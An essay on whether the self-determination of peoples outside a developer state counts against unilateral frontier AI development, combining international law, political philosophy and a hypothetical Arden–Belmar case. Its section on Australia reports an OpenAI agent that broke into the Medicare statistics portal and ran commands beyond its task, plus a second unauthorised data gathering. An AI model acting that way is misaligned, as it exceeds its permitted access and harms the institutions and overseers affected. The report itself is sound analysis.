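# Self-determination of affected peoples as an argument against unilateral AI risk

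## Peoples, self-determination and AI risk that crosses borders

Self-determination is the right of a people to decide its political status and pursue its own economic, social and cultural development. After 1945 it became the main legal ground on which colonies claimed independence. It also bears on a newer dispute about whether one country may build artificial intelligence that could endanger the rest of the world.

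Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems at a given time and those that companies are building to surpass them. A developer state is one that allows this work on its territory. It can argue that its people has the right to choose its own future, including by building frontier AI. Critics can answer with the symmetry objection: every other people has the same right, so no people can use it to justify endangering the others. They object to risk imposition, which means exposing others to a chance of serious harm that they have not agreed to bear. An affected people is one outside the developer state whose society frontier AI development could end or remake.

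### People, state and government

A people is a group with a shared political life that can claim to govern itself. A people can exist without a state, though everyday talk often treats "France" and "the French people" as interchangeable, usually without much harm. Kurds live across Turkey, Iraq, Iran and Syria without a state of their own. Prussia, Austria and Russia ended the Polish-Lithuanian state in 1795, and Poles founded a new Polish state in 1918.

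A state is a legal entity, usually defined by the four criteria of the Montevideo Convention of 1933: a permanent population, a defined territory, a government and the capacity to deal with other states. A government is the set of officials and institutions that run the state at a given time. A coup replaces the government but leaves the state and the people in place. This distinction matters for AI because companies do most of the building and governments allow it, but the right to self-determination belongs to the people. A government that approves a project may or may not speak for its people.

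No treaty defines "people". Experts convened by UNESCO in 1989 drew up a working list of features, including a common history, language, culture, territory and economic life, and added that the group should want to be a people. There are more peoples than states by these criteria. The UN's 2007 declaration on indigenous peoples recognizes that they too have the right of self-determination, inside the states where they live.

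Beverley and Limbaugh (2025), in *Ontological Foundations of State Sovereignty*, treat statehood as a means by which a people can exercise self-determination. On their account, a sovereign state needs enough authority at home and enough independence from outsiders, but neither has to be absolute. A state with absolute authority could enslave its own citizens and so destroy what sovereignty should protect. They compare state authority to that of parents, which is justified but which others may override when the child is in danger. They are concerned with states that fail their own people and do not discuss states that endanger other peoples. Still, if self-determination justifies sovereignty, a developer state that invokes sovereignty is relying on a principle that also applies to every other people.

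### The legal texts

Under Article 1(2) of the UN Charter, the organization should promote friendly relations between countries, and these should rest on the "equal rights and self-determination of peoples". The drafters did not explain the phrase, and the colonial powers that signed the Charter in 1945 did not think they were giving up their colonies. The word "equal" matters most for the symmetry objection.

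The principle became a treaty right in 1966, when the General Assembly adopted two human rights covenants with the same first article, one on civil and political rights and the other on economic, social and cultural rights. Beverley and Limbaugh quote the article's wording that all peoples "freely determine their political status" and freely pursue their development. The article also prohibits depriving a people of "its own means of subsistence" and obliges ratifying states to respect the right. The United States ratified the civil and political covenant in 1992, and China ratified the economic, social and cultural one in 2001. Neither has ratified the other covenant, but the shared first article binds them both.

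In 1970 the UN General Assembly adopted the Friendly Relations Declaration by consensus. Under it, peoples have the right to determine their political status "without external interference", and every state has a duty to respect that right. The passage on self-determination does not authorize the breakup of a state whose government represents the whole people of its territory without distinction of race, creed or color. Assembly declarations do not bind states as treaties do, but the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, has relied on this one as evidence of customary law, the unwritten law that general state practice creates.

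Lawyers divide the right to self-determination into an internal and an external part. Internal self-determination means that a people pursues its own development within an existing state, for example by electing representatives or running regional institutions. External self-determination concerns a people's international status, including independence, association with or integration into another state, and freedom from foreign rule. In its 1998 opinion on whether Quebec could secede, the Supreme Court of Canada held that peoples normally fulfill the right internally, and that a right to secede arises at most in extreme cases such as colonial rule.

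A foreign AI project does not fit well into the division between internal and external self-determination. If the project destroyed a society, it would end both. If the society survived but became dependent, it would keep its flag and its seat at the United Nations, and its people would mainly lose internal self-determination, which is control over their own affairs. But the cause of that loss would lie abroad, where internal self-determination gives them no vote.

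The International Court of Justice treats respect for self-determination as an obligation *erga omnes*, one that each state owes to all the others. It said so in 1995, after Portugal sued Australia over a treaty with Indonesia about the seabed off East Timor, which Indonesia was then occupying. The court accepted that the people of East Timor had the right to self-determination but declined to decide the case, because it could not judge Australia's conduct without judging Indonesia's, and Indonesia had not accepted its jurisdiction. In its 2019 opinion on the Chagos Archipelago, which Britain had detached from Mauritius before Mauritius became independent, the court reasoned that because the obligation is owed to all states, they all have a legal interest in protecting the right. A state could therefore object to the treatment of a people that is not its own, though the court may still be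 unable to decide the dispute, as in the East Timor case.

These rulings came out of decolonization and foreign occupation. International courts have also heard disputes over harm that crosses borders, but the court has yet to rule that a people's self-determination protects it from the risks of another country's technology. Anyone who applies the right to frontier AI is extending it and has to justify the extension.

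### Who builds frontier AI, and what it could do to other societies

The United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%, according to estimates in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The report is the first assessment by the panel, a body of 40 experts that the General Assembly established in 2025. Companies in the two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three frontier companies in the United States and a changing group of dozens in China.

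Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* describes a contest between the two countries in which private laboratories increasingly rival states in power and reach. So a developer state need not own or direct the project, and may only have let a company pursue it.

The United Nations panel reports that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the experts needed to evaluate a frontier model, and that most UN members rely on systems they can neither build nor inspect.

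Such systems could affect another society in two ways, and an argument that works for one may fail for the other. A society ends when its members die, or when the institutions through which they act together collapse beyond repair. The panel considers catastrophic outcomes possible and notes a lack of reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI. UN News' *‘The science is here’* (2026) quotes the panel's co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, as saying that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or through malicious users. This is a weaker claim than an estimate of how likely the harm is, and the symmetry objection has to rely on a probability that nobody knows well.

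A society is remade when it survives and keeps its borders and elections, but AI systems that people elsewhere own and control deeply change its economy, administration, public debate or culture. The panel warns of displaced workers, a weakening of the shared reality on which democratic debate relies, and the erasure of cultures and languages. Some of the change would be welcome. For example, the panel describes health workers in poor regions who give better care with AI tools adapted to local languages.

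Catastrophe and dependence differ in who bears them and in what can follow. If a system destroyed societies everywhere, the developer state's own people would die too, and no one would remain to receive an apology or compensation. A dependent people can still complain, and can sometimes undo the dependence, though with some loss. Dependence can also be lopsided, with one country getting the income and control while another has to adjust. It often comes with a kind of consent that a catastrophe lacks, because a ministry or hospital abroad buys the system in the belief that it works.

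### An AI agent in an Australian health database

An AI system built in one country can reach into the institutions of another. In September 2026, the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an AI agent belonging to the American company OpenAI had accessed a government database of health statistics. An AI agent is a system that plans and acts toward a goal with little human oversight. Albanese was in New York for the UN General Assembly, and he made the disclosure on the day of the Security Council's first meeting on safety risks from advanced AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). At that meeting, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance."

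Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. An internal OpenAI agent, which lacked the safeguards of the company's public models, had the task of researching medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. Then, in the early hours of June 19 Australian time, it broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It found a way to run commands on the server, read parts of the program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

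The company's security staff had documented the incident by August 12. They emailed the Australian agency on September 10, using an address meant for tips from the public, and the agency's staff noticed the email about a day and a half later. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email was sent. ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026) reported that OpenAI disclosed a second case in October, in which a model had gathered unpublished fire statistics from a state agency in New South Wales.

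The damage was slight. Albanese called the direct implications "minor" in Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said in Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) that the information was "not particularly sensitive". The breach did not end or remake anything, and calling it a violation of Australia's self-determination would exaggerate its effect. It better illustrates the position of an affected people. OpenAI decided for itself how closely to watch its models during an internal evaluation. Australia had no part in that decision and learned of the result from the company almost three months later.

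No one had set out to interfere, either. Marles's complaint was that nobody had asked the agent to do what it did, and OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) conceded that the company's models had accessed government websites "in ways they were not authorised to". Rules against foreign interference were developed for deliberate acts, such as sending troops or funding a coup, so they fit this sort of accident poorly.

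Australia could still act at home. Its government closed the portal and now plans an AI safety regulator that could penalize companies that refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cybersecurity incidents quickly. A smaller country without an AI safety institute or a round-the-clock cybersecurity center would have had fewer resources to respond.

### Arden and Belmar

People often disagree about both the facts and the principles in real incidents, so an invented case with fixed facts makes the principles easier to examine. Arden, a country of 60 million people, holds a fair referendum in which a majority votes to build a very powerful AI system. Arden's own assessors estimate a 2% chance that the system will destroy human societies everywhere. They also estimate a 40% chance that, within ten years, the industries and public administration of another country, Belmar, will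 depend on systems run from Arden. Belmar has 4 million people and no AI laboratory, and its citizens had no vote in the referendum.

The numbers are stipulated, not forecasts about any real system, and neither country stands for a real one. The referendum is fair so that nobody can dismiss the project as the work of a government that ignores its own people. The risk figures come from Arden's own assessors so that Arden cannot dismiss them as foreign alarm. Actual developer states are less clear-cut cases. The United States, for example, has no national referendum, and companies there start their projects without one.

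If destroying a society means killing everyone in it, a 2% chance means 80,000 expected deaths in Belmar and 1.2 million in Arden. If the risk extends to the whole world, about 8.2 billion people, the figure is about 164 million, and Arden's population is less than 1% of those exposed. The 40% can't be converted into a similar figure. Belmar might be richer and better administered with Arden's systems than without them, and its people could still object that they no longer govern it.

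## The affected peoples' claim

Belmar's citizens could object to Arden's project without disputing its risk figures or the fairness of its referendum. They could raise the symmetry objection, which has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Every people has a right to self-determination, and so to author its own future.
2. All peoples hold this right equally.
3. An act from outside that could end a society, or irreversibly remake it, takes that authorship away.
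4. So a developer state's own right to self-determination cannot by itself justify such an act.

The conclusion is narrow. It removes one justification for building the system and leaves open whether Arden has others.

### Testing the steps

Almost every government accepts that peoples have a right to self-determination, but "authoring a future" covers more than lawyers usually mean by that right. In *National Self-Determination*, the philosophers Margalit and Raz (1990) distinguish a right to decide whether a territory becomes a separate state from the wider value of self-government, which includes a group's control over its social and economic environment. The symmetry objection relies on the wider value. Margalit and Raz also set aside the complaints that poorer countries make, in the name of self-determination, against multinational companies and the World Bank. Belmar's worry about depending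 on Arden's systems is a similar complaint, so Belmar can use their reasoning but can't claim that their conclusion covers its case.

The UN Charter supports the claim that all peoples hold the right equally, but UN practice has been narrower. In *The right to self-determination in international politics*, Freeman (1999) describes how governments long confined the right to European colonies, peoples under racist rule and peoples under foreign occupation, and did not extend it to the Tibetans. He quotes the political scientist Rupert Emerson, who thought it "beyond dispute" that not all peoples have the right. But these doubts are mostly about groups that want their own state, and Belmar already has one. Even under the remedial theory, which allows secession only as a last resort against serious and persistent human rights violations, a people can have a claim against other states. Stateless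 peoples are in a weaker position, and if the objection protects Belmar but not the Kurds, it does not protect all peoples equally.

The same right may also carry more weight for one people than for another. Margalit and Raz think that numbers matter, other things being equal, because a group's interests matter for what they do for its members. Arden has 15 times Belmar's population and could argue that more people stand to gain from its choice. That argument would not help Arden justify the 2% risk, which falls on everyone in the world.

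The claim that an outside act can take authorship away is easiest to accept when the act ends a society. For the act to violate anyone's rights, someone must be responsible for it, since an earthquake can end a society without doing so. Those killed would also have a more direct grievance, based on their right to life. Margalit and Raz similarly argue that invasion is wrong because it settles a dispute by force, regardless of who has the better title to the land.

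Deciding when a society has been remade is harder, because societies adopt foreign tools and ideas all the time. The word "irreversibly" limits the claim to changes that a people cannot undo by its own decisions. Belmar's dependence would count if leaving Arden's systems were impossible or ruinous, but probably not if it were merely expensive. Including the word "could" also means counting a risk of losing authorship as an actual loss, which many people would reject.

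Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not quite follow. The objection also needs the premise that the right to self-determination does not include permission to destroy another people's ability to exercise it. Equal rights alone do not forbid one holder from harming another. For example, two bakers in the same town have an equal right to trade, and one may put the other out of business by selling better bread. But the losing baker keeps the right to trade and can open another shop, while a people whose society has ended can no longer exercise self-determination. The extra premise is plausible because, without it, every people could take the right from every other, and the right would protect nobody.

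Margalit and Raz accept such a limit. They hold that a group may found a state only if it takes measures to prevent grave damage to the just interests of other countries, such as free-trade agreements, access to ports or demilitarized zones. They are writing about new states, but it would be strange if a people owed its neighbors this care only when it became independent. The limit is not universal in the literature. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on secession, theories of the right to secede share the problematic assumption that the risks of secession do not affect the right.

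### A reply to Arden, or a claim of Belmar's own

Belmar can use the argument purely as a reply. Arden says that peoples may choose their own future, and Belmar answers that, if so, Belmar may too. Belmar does not need to explain why self-determination is valuable, or even believe that it is. A philosopher who thinks that only individuals have rights could make the same reply on Belmar's behalf.

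Belmar's reply works only if Arden appeals to self-determination. If Arden argues instead that a hostile rival will build the system first, or that the system will cure diseases worldwide, it no longer relies on the premise that Belmar turned against it, and Belmar needs a different answer. But some appeals to security also rely on self-determination. If Arden says it must build the system so that its people can go on governing themselves, Belmar can reply as before.

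Belmar can also make a claim of its own and object to the project even if Arden never mentioned self-determination. This claim is more robust but takes more work to establish. Belmar has to show why a people's control over its own future deserves protection, and how much, because it has to weigh that control against Arden's security or the patients the system might cure.

### Why self-rule might be worth protecting

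Margalit and Raz start from the well-being of individuals. People take most of their goals, including their careers, family customs and pastimes, from the culture they grow up in, and their self-respect depends partly on how others regard their group. Margalit and Raz call a large group "encompassing" if its culture covers many areas of life and people belong to it without having to achieve anything. The Irish are such a group, while novel readers and the supporters of Tottenham Football Club are not. Margalit and Raz value self-government as a means, because the group's members are best placed to judge whether it can prosper without independence. They deny that a group needs its own state for any deeper reason, since people can also express their identity in the politics of a multinational state.

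On this account, Belmar has a strong objection to the 2% risk, which threatens its whole culture and everyone in it. Its objection to depending on Arden's systems is weaker. If Belmar's language and customs flourished under those systems, dependence would not endanger its prosperity, though it might endanger its self-respect. Margalit and Raz hold that people's own perceptions count in matters of dignity, even when those perceptions are unjustified.

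Other philosophers think self-determination is valuable for the control itself. Daniel Philpott argued in *In Defense of Self-Determination* (1995) that members of a self-governing group shape their political surroundings more directly and are therefore more autonomous as individuals. Allen Buchanan objected that citizens of a democracy do not govern themselves, because majorities govern them. A Belmar voter on the losing side gets a policy she opposed, just as she might if Arden decided. Still, she can try to persuade her neighbors before the next election, which she cannot do in Arden.

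In *The Ethics of Secession and a Normative Theory of Nationalism*, Moore avoids Buchanan's objection by appealing to collective autonomy, which belongs to the group and which she ties to the land where the group governs itself. In *Self-Determination and the Value of Nationality*, Maguire (2024) argues that members of a nation have a valuable relationship, and that respecting such relationships requires outsiders to leave them some autonomy. Similarly, a friend should not run a couple's marriage, even if the friend could run it better. Maguire calls the resulting claim against interference presumptive, so a good enough reason can defeat it.

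The end of colonial rule is a good test of these theories, because most people agree that it was right. Most also think that a colonial power would do wrong by staying even if it respected basic rights. Stilz (2015), in *Decolonization and Self-Determination*, points out that bad government alone cannot explain this view. She argues that citizens are "makers" of their institutions as well as "takers" who benefit from them. They sustain a state together by voting, paying taxes and obeying the law. If the state protects their basic rights and most of them affirm the arrangement, they can see it as their own creation, which an equally good foreign government could not replace.

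Belmar's best case against dependence comes from Stilz's account. If officials and engineers in Arden ran Belmar's benefits system more fairly than Belmar ever had, they would resemble a well-meaning colonial administration. But Arden has conquered nobody, and Belmar's own ministries may have signed the contracts. A people that freely hands over a task is still making its own institutions, at least as long as it can take the task back.

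Most people may not care much about politics, which raises a doubt about all the theories based on autonomy. Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels report in *Democracy for Realists* (2016) that, in surveys from the mid-1980s, over 60% of Americans thought the government spent too little on "assistance to the poor", but only 20 to 25% thought so about "welfare". If opinions change so much with the wording, losing control over policy may matter little to most people. Stilz reasonably replies that she cannot name all the deans at her university and does not go to college-wide faculty meetings, but would be upset if it merged with another university. People may likewise notice their attachment to self-rule only when someone threatens it.

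### Lost shield, complaint or veto

Belmar could draw conclusions of three different strengths, and each requires it to prove more than the one before.

| Conclusion | What it means for Arden | What Belmar has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Arden loses its shield | It needs a justification other than its own right to self-determination | Peoples hold the right equally, and the right does not permit them to destroy one another's use of it |
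| Belmar has a complaint | It owes Belmar justification, negotiation or redress | In addition, self-rule is valuable enough to create duties for outsiders, and the project threatens it |
| Belmar has a veto | It must stop if Belmar refuses | In addition, Belmar's claim outweighs Arden's reasons, and Belmar is the one who may judge this |

If Arden cannot defend its decision by appealing to self-determination, the referendum no longer settles whether it may go ahead. Even a unanimous vote would show only what Arden's people want. But the reply alone does not entitle Belmar to demand anything, and Arden may still go ahead if it has another good justification.

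Belmar needs a claim of its own to have a complaint. If it has one, it has a right to an answer even if Arden's reasons are good. In the case of the 2% risk, Arden would have to answer before it built anything. It could show Belmar its assessors' evidence, explain why it had not chosen a safer design, and pay for precautions. In the case of dependence, the two have more room to bargain. Belmar might ask for a copy of the systems that it could run itself, or for money to keep enough trained staff to take over if Arden withdrew.

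A veto is much harder to defend. Margalit and Raz write that the right to self-determination is "neither absolute nor unconditional", and Stilz and Maguire also allow other considerations to override it. Margalit and Raz think a people's decision within its right is binding even when it is mistaken, because the right concerns who decides, not what would be best. But they mean decisions about the people's own territory, and the laboratory is in Arden, not in the territory of the peoples who would claim the veto.

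The same right to self-determination also counts against a veto, because Belmar's 4 million people would be deciding part of the future of Arden's 60 million. Belmar can answer that the losses are unequal. Without the system, Arden would keep its parliament, its culture and everyone alive, while Belmar might lose all of these if the system is built. This answer is strong when the concern is the 2% risk, unless Arden's own survival depends on building the system. It is weaker when the concern is dependence, because there Belmar mainly needs a veto over its own purchases, which it already has if it can afford to refuse them.

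Another difficulty is that every other people would also have a veto. If 192 states each had to agree, and each independently had a 99% chance of agreeing, the chance that all of them would agree is about 15%. A single government could hold out for money or favors, or block a project that was good for nearly everyone. Some people would accept this for a technology that might kill everyone, but they would have to argue for it from the size of the danger, because equality among peoples does not justify it.

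### Why a vote in Arden would not be enough

The symmetry objection is easy to confuse with the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in making it. Stilz's *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle*, which criticizes the principle, defines that say as a right to take part in the decision procedure, for example by voting. Belmar's citizens could use the principle to ask for ballots in Arden's referendum, whereas in the symmetry objection they ask to keep making their own decisions in Belmar.

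Voting might give the people of Belmar very little influence over the outcome. Suppose all 64 million people in the two countries voted. If everyone in Belmar voted no and 54% of Arden voted yes, the project would win by 32.4 million votes to 31.6 million. Everyone would have had an equal say, but Belmar would have decided nothing as a people. If the whole world voted because the whole world was at risk, Belmar would have about 0.05% of the votes.

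In an earlier article, Stilz imagines a similar case in which France overthrows Muammar Qaddafi in 2011, annexes Libya, governs it justly and gives every Libyan full voting rights. Before the annexation, France holds a joint referendum of the French and Libyans, which the French majority wins. The annexation still seems wrong, because Libya never had a separate say. In a real example, Ireland elected members to the British parliament from 1801 until independence in 1922, but many of the Irish still did not regard that parliament as their own.

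The all-affected principle is also broader than the symmetry objection. Higher interest rates in Arden would affect Belmar's exporters, who could ask for a say under the all-affected principle. They would have no case under the symmetry objection, because higher rates do not end or irreversibly remake a society.

The objection and the all-affected principle differ less, however, in the case of catastrophe. Belmar cannot protect itself against the 2% risk by any decision of its own, because the danger comes from a building in another country. To keep its own future, it needs some influence over Arden's choice, which is close to what the all-affected principle would give it. The objection therefore differs most clearly from the principle in the case of dependence, where Belmar's complaint is also easier to dispute.

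### Who makes the case about AI

Politicians and commentators complained repeatedly in 2026 that a few companies and two governments were making decisions about frontier AI for everyone. They mostly based the complaint on safety or fairness, seldom on self-rule.

The most official statement was *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the office of the President of the Republic of Finland published on September 21. It was signed by the president of the European Commission and by leaders and ministers of 20 countries: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Anthony Albanese signed for Australia the same week he disclosed the Medicare breach. A day after publication, Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries in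 *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* and noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed.

The signatories made three demands:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation.
- Governments and regional organizations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents and give countries in every region access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
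- UN members should build on existing mechanisms and explore a new international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI capabilities cross certain thresholds.

The text covers safety and oversight but does not mention self-determination, and the leaders do not call for the consent of the countries that bear the risk. They want AI to remain under "human direction, oversight and control", which people in California could provide without involving those countries. Their third demand comes closest to the affected peoples' claim. If Arden's system crossed a threshold, Belmar might get a seat at a meeting where Arden had to explain itself, which is roughly what a complaint would give it and much less than a veto.

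In *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, an essay for TIME, the Cornell University computer scientist Vashistha (2026) argues that the billions of people outside the United States and China deserve a say in what AI is for, whose needs it serves and how governments regulate it. According to Newsroom America's summary, *TIME Essay Warns AI Race Leaves Most of the World Behind* (2026), he objects that schools and hospitals around the world use AI whose safety standards and supported languages are mostly decided elsewhere. Fairer standards and more languages would meet much of this complaint, even if other countries still depended on foreign models.

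Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, objects to who writes the rules. On September 29, AI executives signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House under which outside auditors would report to each company's own board and not to any public authority. Görgen complains that the rest of the world was absent from such meetings. He adds that after notifying Australia, OpenAI published a list of incidents that omitted the Medicare breach. Including the rest of the world in these meetings would answer much of his objection, which is about exclusion and accountability.

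Des Browne, a former British defense secretary, focuses more directly on self-rule in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a 2026 commentary for the London defense institute RUSI. He argues that superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than humans in every domain, would compromise British sovereignty and "strip all states of their sovereignty", wherever someone built it. He wants Britain to prohibit it at home and then persuade other states to join a global ban.

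Browne's argument comes close to the symmetry objection, but it appeals to an interest that all states share rather than a right that one people holds against another, because he fears that the AI itself would take control from everyone, including its makers. He also signed a 2025 appeal to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be safe and there is "widespread public consent". He does not specify which public has to consent, and Arden could say that its own public already has.

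## The developer state's claim

Almost everything a country does affects foreigners. When Arden builds a container port or stops subsidizing wheat, someone in Belmar loses money or a job. If Arden needed permission from every country its decisions affected, it could decide little for itself. So a developer state can argue that self-determination must include the right to make choices that outsiders dislike and that leave them worse off, and that building frontier AI is one of these choices.

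The simplest version of this position is the non-interference model, in which self-determination means sole authority within one's borders. (Iris Marion Young proposed a rival model, in which peoples who affect each other need shared rules.) Anna Stilz offers a more careful version. Her account of colonial rule gave Belmar its best case against dependence, and she also gives Arden its best case for deciding alone, though with limits that Arden may not like.

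### Affecting people without asking them

In *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle*, Stilz starts from an example by the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick. Four men propose to the same woman. Her answer will greatly affect all four men and anyone else who hopes to marry one of them, but nobody thinks she and the four men should vote on whom she marries. She ought to consider her suitors' feelings, for example by turning them down kindly, but she does not owe them a say in the decision. Nozick concluded that some ways of affecting other people are "within the rights of the affecter".

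Defenders of the all-affected principle have tried to narrow it to avoid this result. One proposal counts only effects on people's self-determination and self-development, but marrying the person one loves is surely part of developing one's life, so the suitors would still have a say. Another proposal gives people influence in proportion to their stake. The woman would then have the largest say, but her suitors, parents and friends would each have a smaller one, and Stilz doubts that they should have any.

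Stilz thinks organizations have similar rights. Harvard University rejected 35,315 applicants in 2016, more than its students and faculty combined. If the applicants could vote on admissions, Harvard would probably have to admit them, and it would struggle to teach as it intends to. A people can have such rights too. Stilz imagines the Navajo Nation, which governs itself within the United States, choosing between English-only and Navajo-language teaching in its elementary schools. The choice affects the profits of textbook salesmen and the job prospects of English teachers, but she thinks only the Navajo should make it.

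In these examples, the people without a say lose nothing they had a right to. The suitors had no right to marry the woman, and the salesmen had no right to the Navajo's business. So the examples show that being affected does not by itself entitle anyone to a say, but they don't show what a people may do when its choice endangers the lives of others. Stilz accepts that duties of justice limit all these rights. For example, Harvard may not reject applicants because of their race, religion or sex, and parents may not leave a child uneducated.

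Someone has to decide where such rights end, and the political theorist Arash Abizadeh has argued that the self-determination of separate peoples derives from that of a global public. Stilz replies that a majority's authority also has limits. If a federal or worldwide majority voted to abolish the Navajo government and merge the Navajo people into a larger state against their will, they would have no reason to treat the vote as binding. Arden could likewise ignore a world vote to dissolve its parliament, but it would have a weaker case for ignoring a vote that only forbade it to build one machine.

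### Counting interests and sharing power

Stilz distinguishes two demands that affected people might make. Substantive justification requires decision makers to take outsiders' important interests into account and look for a fair balance. Procedural justification requires them to give outsiders some power over the decision, for example through a vote. She accepts the substantive demand, which she thinks almost every moral theory supports, and argues against a general duty to meet the procedural one.

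A vote can even make the balance less fair. In Stilz's example, factories in Peru, which has about 30 million people, emit pollutants that the wind carries to Bolivia, which has 10 million. The two countries hold a joint vote on emissions. If nearly all Peruvians want to protect the factory jobs, the Bolivians will lose the vote and go on breathing the pollution. They might do better under an international commission that represented their interests and let them appeal, even if neither public had direct control over its decisions.

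Stilz thinks the problem would be worse in a global democracy, at least for now. Dutch voters know little about what people in the Central African Republic need, and would probably put their own country first even if they knew more.

This reasoning only partly supports Arden. Arden can refuse to hold a world referendum on its AI project, but it can't disregard Belmar's interests, just as Peru can't pollute as it likes. A commission might also stop a project that would win a joint vote.

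### A shared political will

A world vote would also give individuals very little control. Each person would share power with seven billion others, and those who lost would live under decisions they rejected. Stilz compares this to a large group of friends voting on what each of them will eat at dinner. Each friend would have more autonomy if she ordered her own meal.

But one vote among 60 million in Arden also decides almost nothing. Stilz therefore needs to explain why national institutions could let Arden's citizens govern themselves when global ones would not do the same for everyone.

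Stilz's explanation is that citizens can share a political will, meaning that they intend to run a political enterprise together and broadly agree on how to run it, even when they disagree about particular decisions. She often disagrees with her university colleagues about whom to hire, but she wants to decide with them. She would feel disrespected if the dean overruled them, even if the dean hired the candidate she had preferred. Citizens who share a political will can likewise regard a decision as their own even if they voted against it. People across the world do not yet share such a will.

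Stilz concludes that voting is neither sufficient nor necessary for self-determination. A majority can outvote an unwilling people, as the French do in her Libyan example, and a people could freely authorize a monarch, provided that the state protected basic rights and the people had some way to change their constitution. A developer state therefore doesn't have to be a democracy to make Stilz's argument, but its citizens must freely support its institutions.

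The dean example also has a limit that matters for Arden. Hiring is the department's own business, but if the department's laboratory were about to poison the campus, the dean could close it without disrespecting anyone.

### Would a veto put Arden under foreign rule?

If Belmar could block the project, Arden's future would partly depend on politicians Arden's voters could not vote out. If enough countries held vetoes over enough decisions, Arden would begin to resemble a protectorate, which has its own government but lets another state control its most important policies.

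Belmar can reply that preventing one act is very different from governing a country. A homeowner whose neighbors can stop her from storing explosives still runs her own household. Arden would still control its taxes, schools and courts, along with any AI systems that did not endanger others.

Arden's fear of foreign rule is a much better argument against a veto than against a common rule. A veto would leave Arden dependent on Belmar's goodwill, since Belmar could refuse for a bad reason or for none. A common rule against exposing other peoples to such dangers would bind Belmar as well, and an impartial body could apply it. This might require intrusive inspections of Arden's data centers, but international inspectors already visit nuclear plants in many countries that nobody regards as foreign-ruled.

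### What restraint would cost

A ban would also change Arden's future. If the system would transform Arden's economy as much as steam power transformed Britain's, a ban would leave its people with a different society from the one they chose. People elsewhere would also lose, including patients in Belmar. On September 23, 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave the UN Security Council an example of the possible benefits. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), he described a molecular machine, whose discovery Anthropic had announced, that might provide a new way to edit genes.

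Delay does irreversible harm to people who die waiting for a cure. The usual reply, that Arden can lift a ban later while nobody can bring back a society that has ended, is therefore true only of Arden's institutions. Suppose a delay of ten years would let engineers reduce the risk of catastrophe from 2% to 1%. With 8.2 billion people exposed, the delay would prevent 82 million expected deaths. It would lead to more deaths than it prevented only if the system would have saved more than 8.2 million people a year, or roughly one in seven of the 60 million or so who die annually. That is a large share, but a powerful enough system might save that many. The comparison leaves out economic growth, which favors building sooner, and future generations, who would never exist after a catastrophe.

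Amodei's example came from existing AI, so it is weak evidence of what a more dangerous system would add. He also warned the council about misuse and loss of control.

Even benefits large enough to justify the risk would not by themselves give Arden the right to decide alone. If cures for patients in Belmar justify the risk, then it should matter whether people in Belmar think the cures are worth it. A surgeon who expects an operation to help a patient still has to get the patient's consent.

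### Building in self-defense

Arden's case for building is stronger if a hostile rival is working on a similar system. If the rival finished first, it might disable Arden's defenses or dictate its policies. Arden would then have lost its self-rule because it tried to respect everyone else's, and it is hard to see why any people should have to accept that.

Belmar can answer that it is not the one threatening Arden. Self-defense can justify force against an attacker, but it is much harder to justify endangering bystanders. The rival can make the same self-defense argument about Arden, so each project is used to justify the other.

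Arden could still argue that its project makes Belmar safer. Suppose the rival's system has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, compared with 2% for Arden's. If Arden finished first and the rival then gave up, the risk would fall from 5% to 2%, and Belmar might welcome the project. If the rival built its system anyway and the two risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 6.9%. So Arden needs evidence that its success would stop the rival, and that an agreement with the rival would not work better.

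Arden's position in the race matters too. The Straits Times' *Trump at UN* (2026) reported that President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly on September 22, "We're leading now over China by a lot." A country with a large lead can give up some of it to take precautions. A system that escaped control would also not protect the self-rule of the people who built it. Yoshua Bengio, the UN panel's co-chair, told the Security Council that individual countries cannot contain the risks of frontier AI, according to Xinhua.

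### The right to catch up

Poorer countries can object that a limit on frontier AI would preserve the lead of rich countries. Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, made a related argument to the Security Council in December 2024. He said that discriminatory barriers undermine the right of all countries, and developing countries in particular, to use new technologies on an equal footing (China Daily, *China's ambassador urges equitable access to bridge North-South divide*, 2024). In *Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong* (2026), Fu linked AI to the UN's 2030 development goals.

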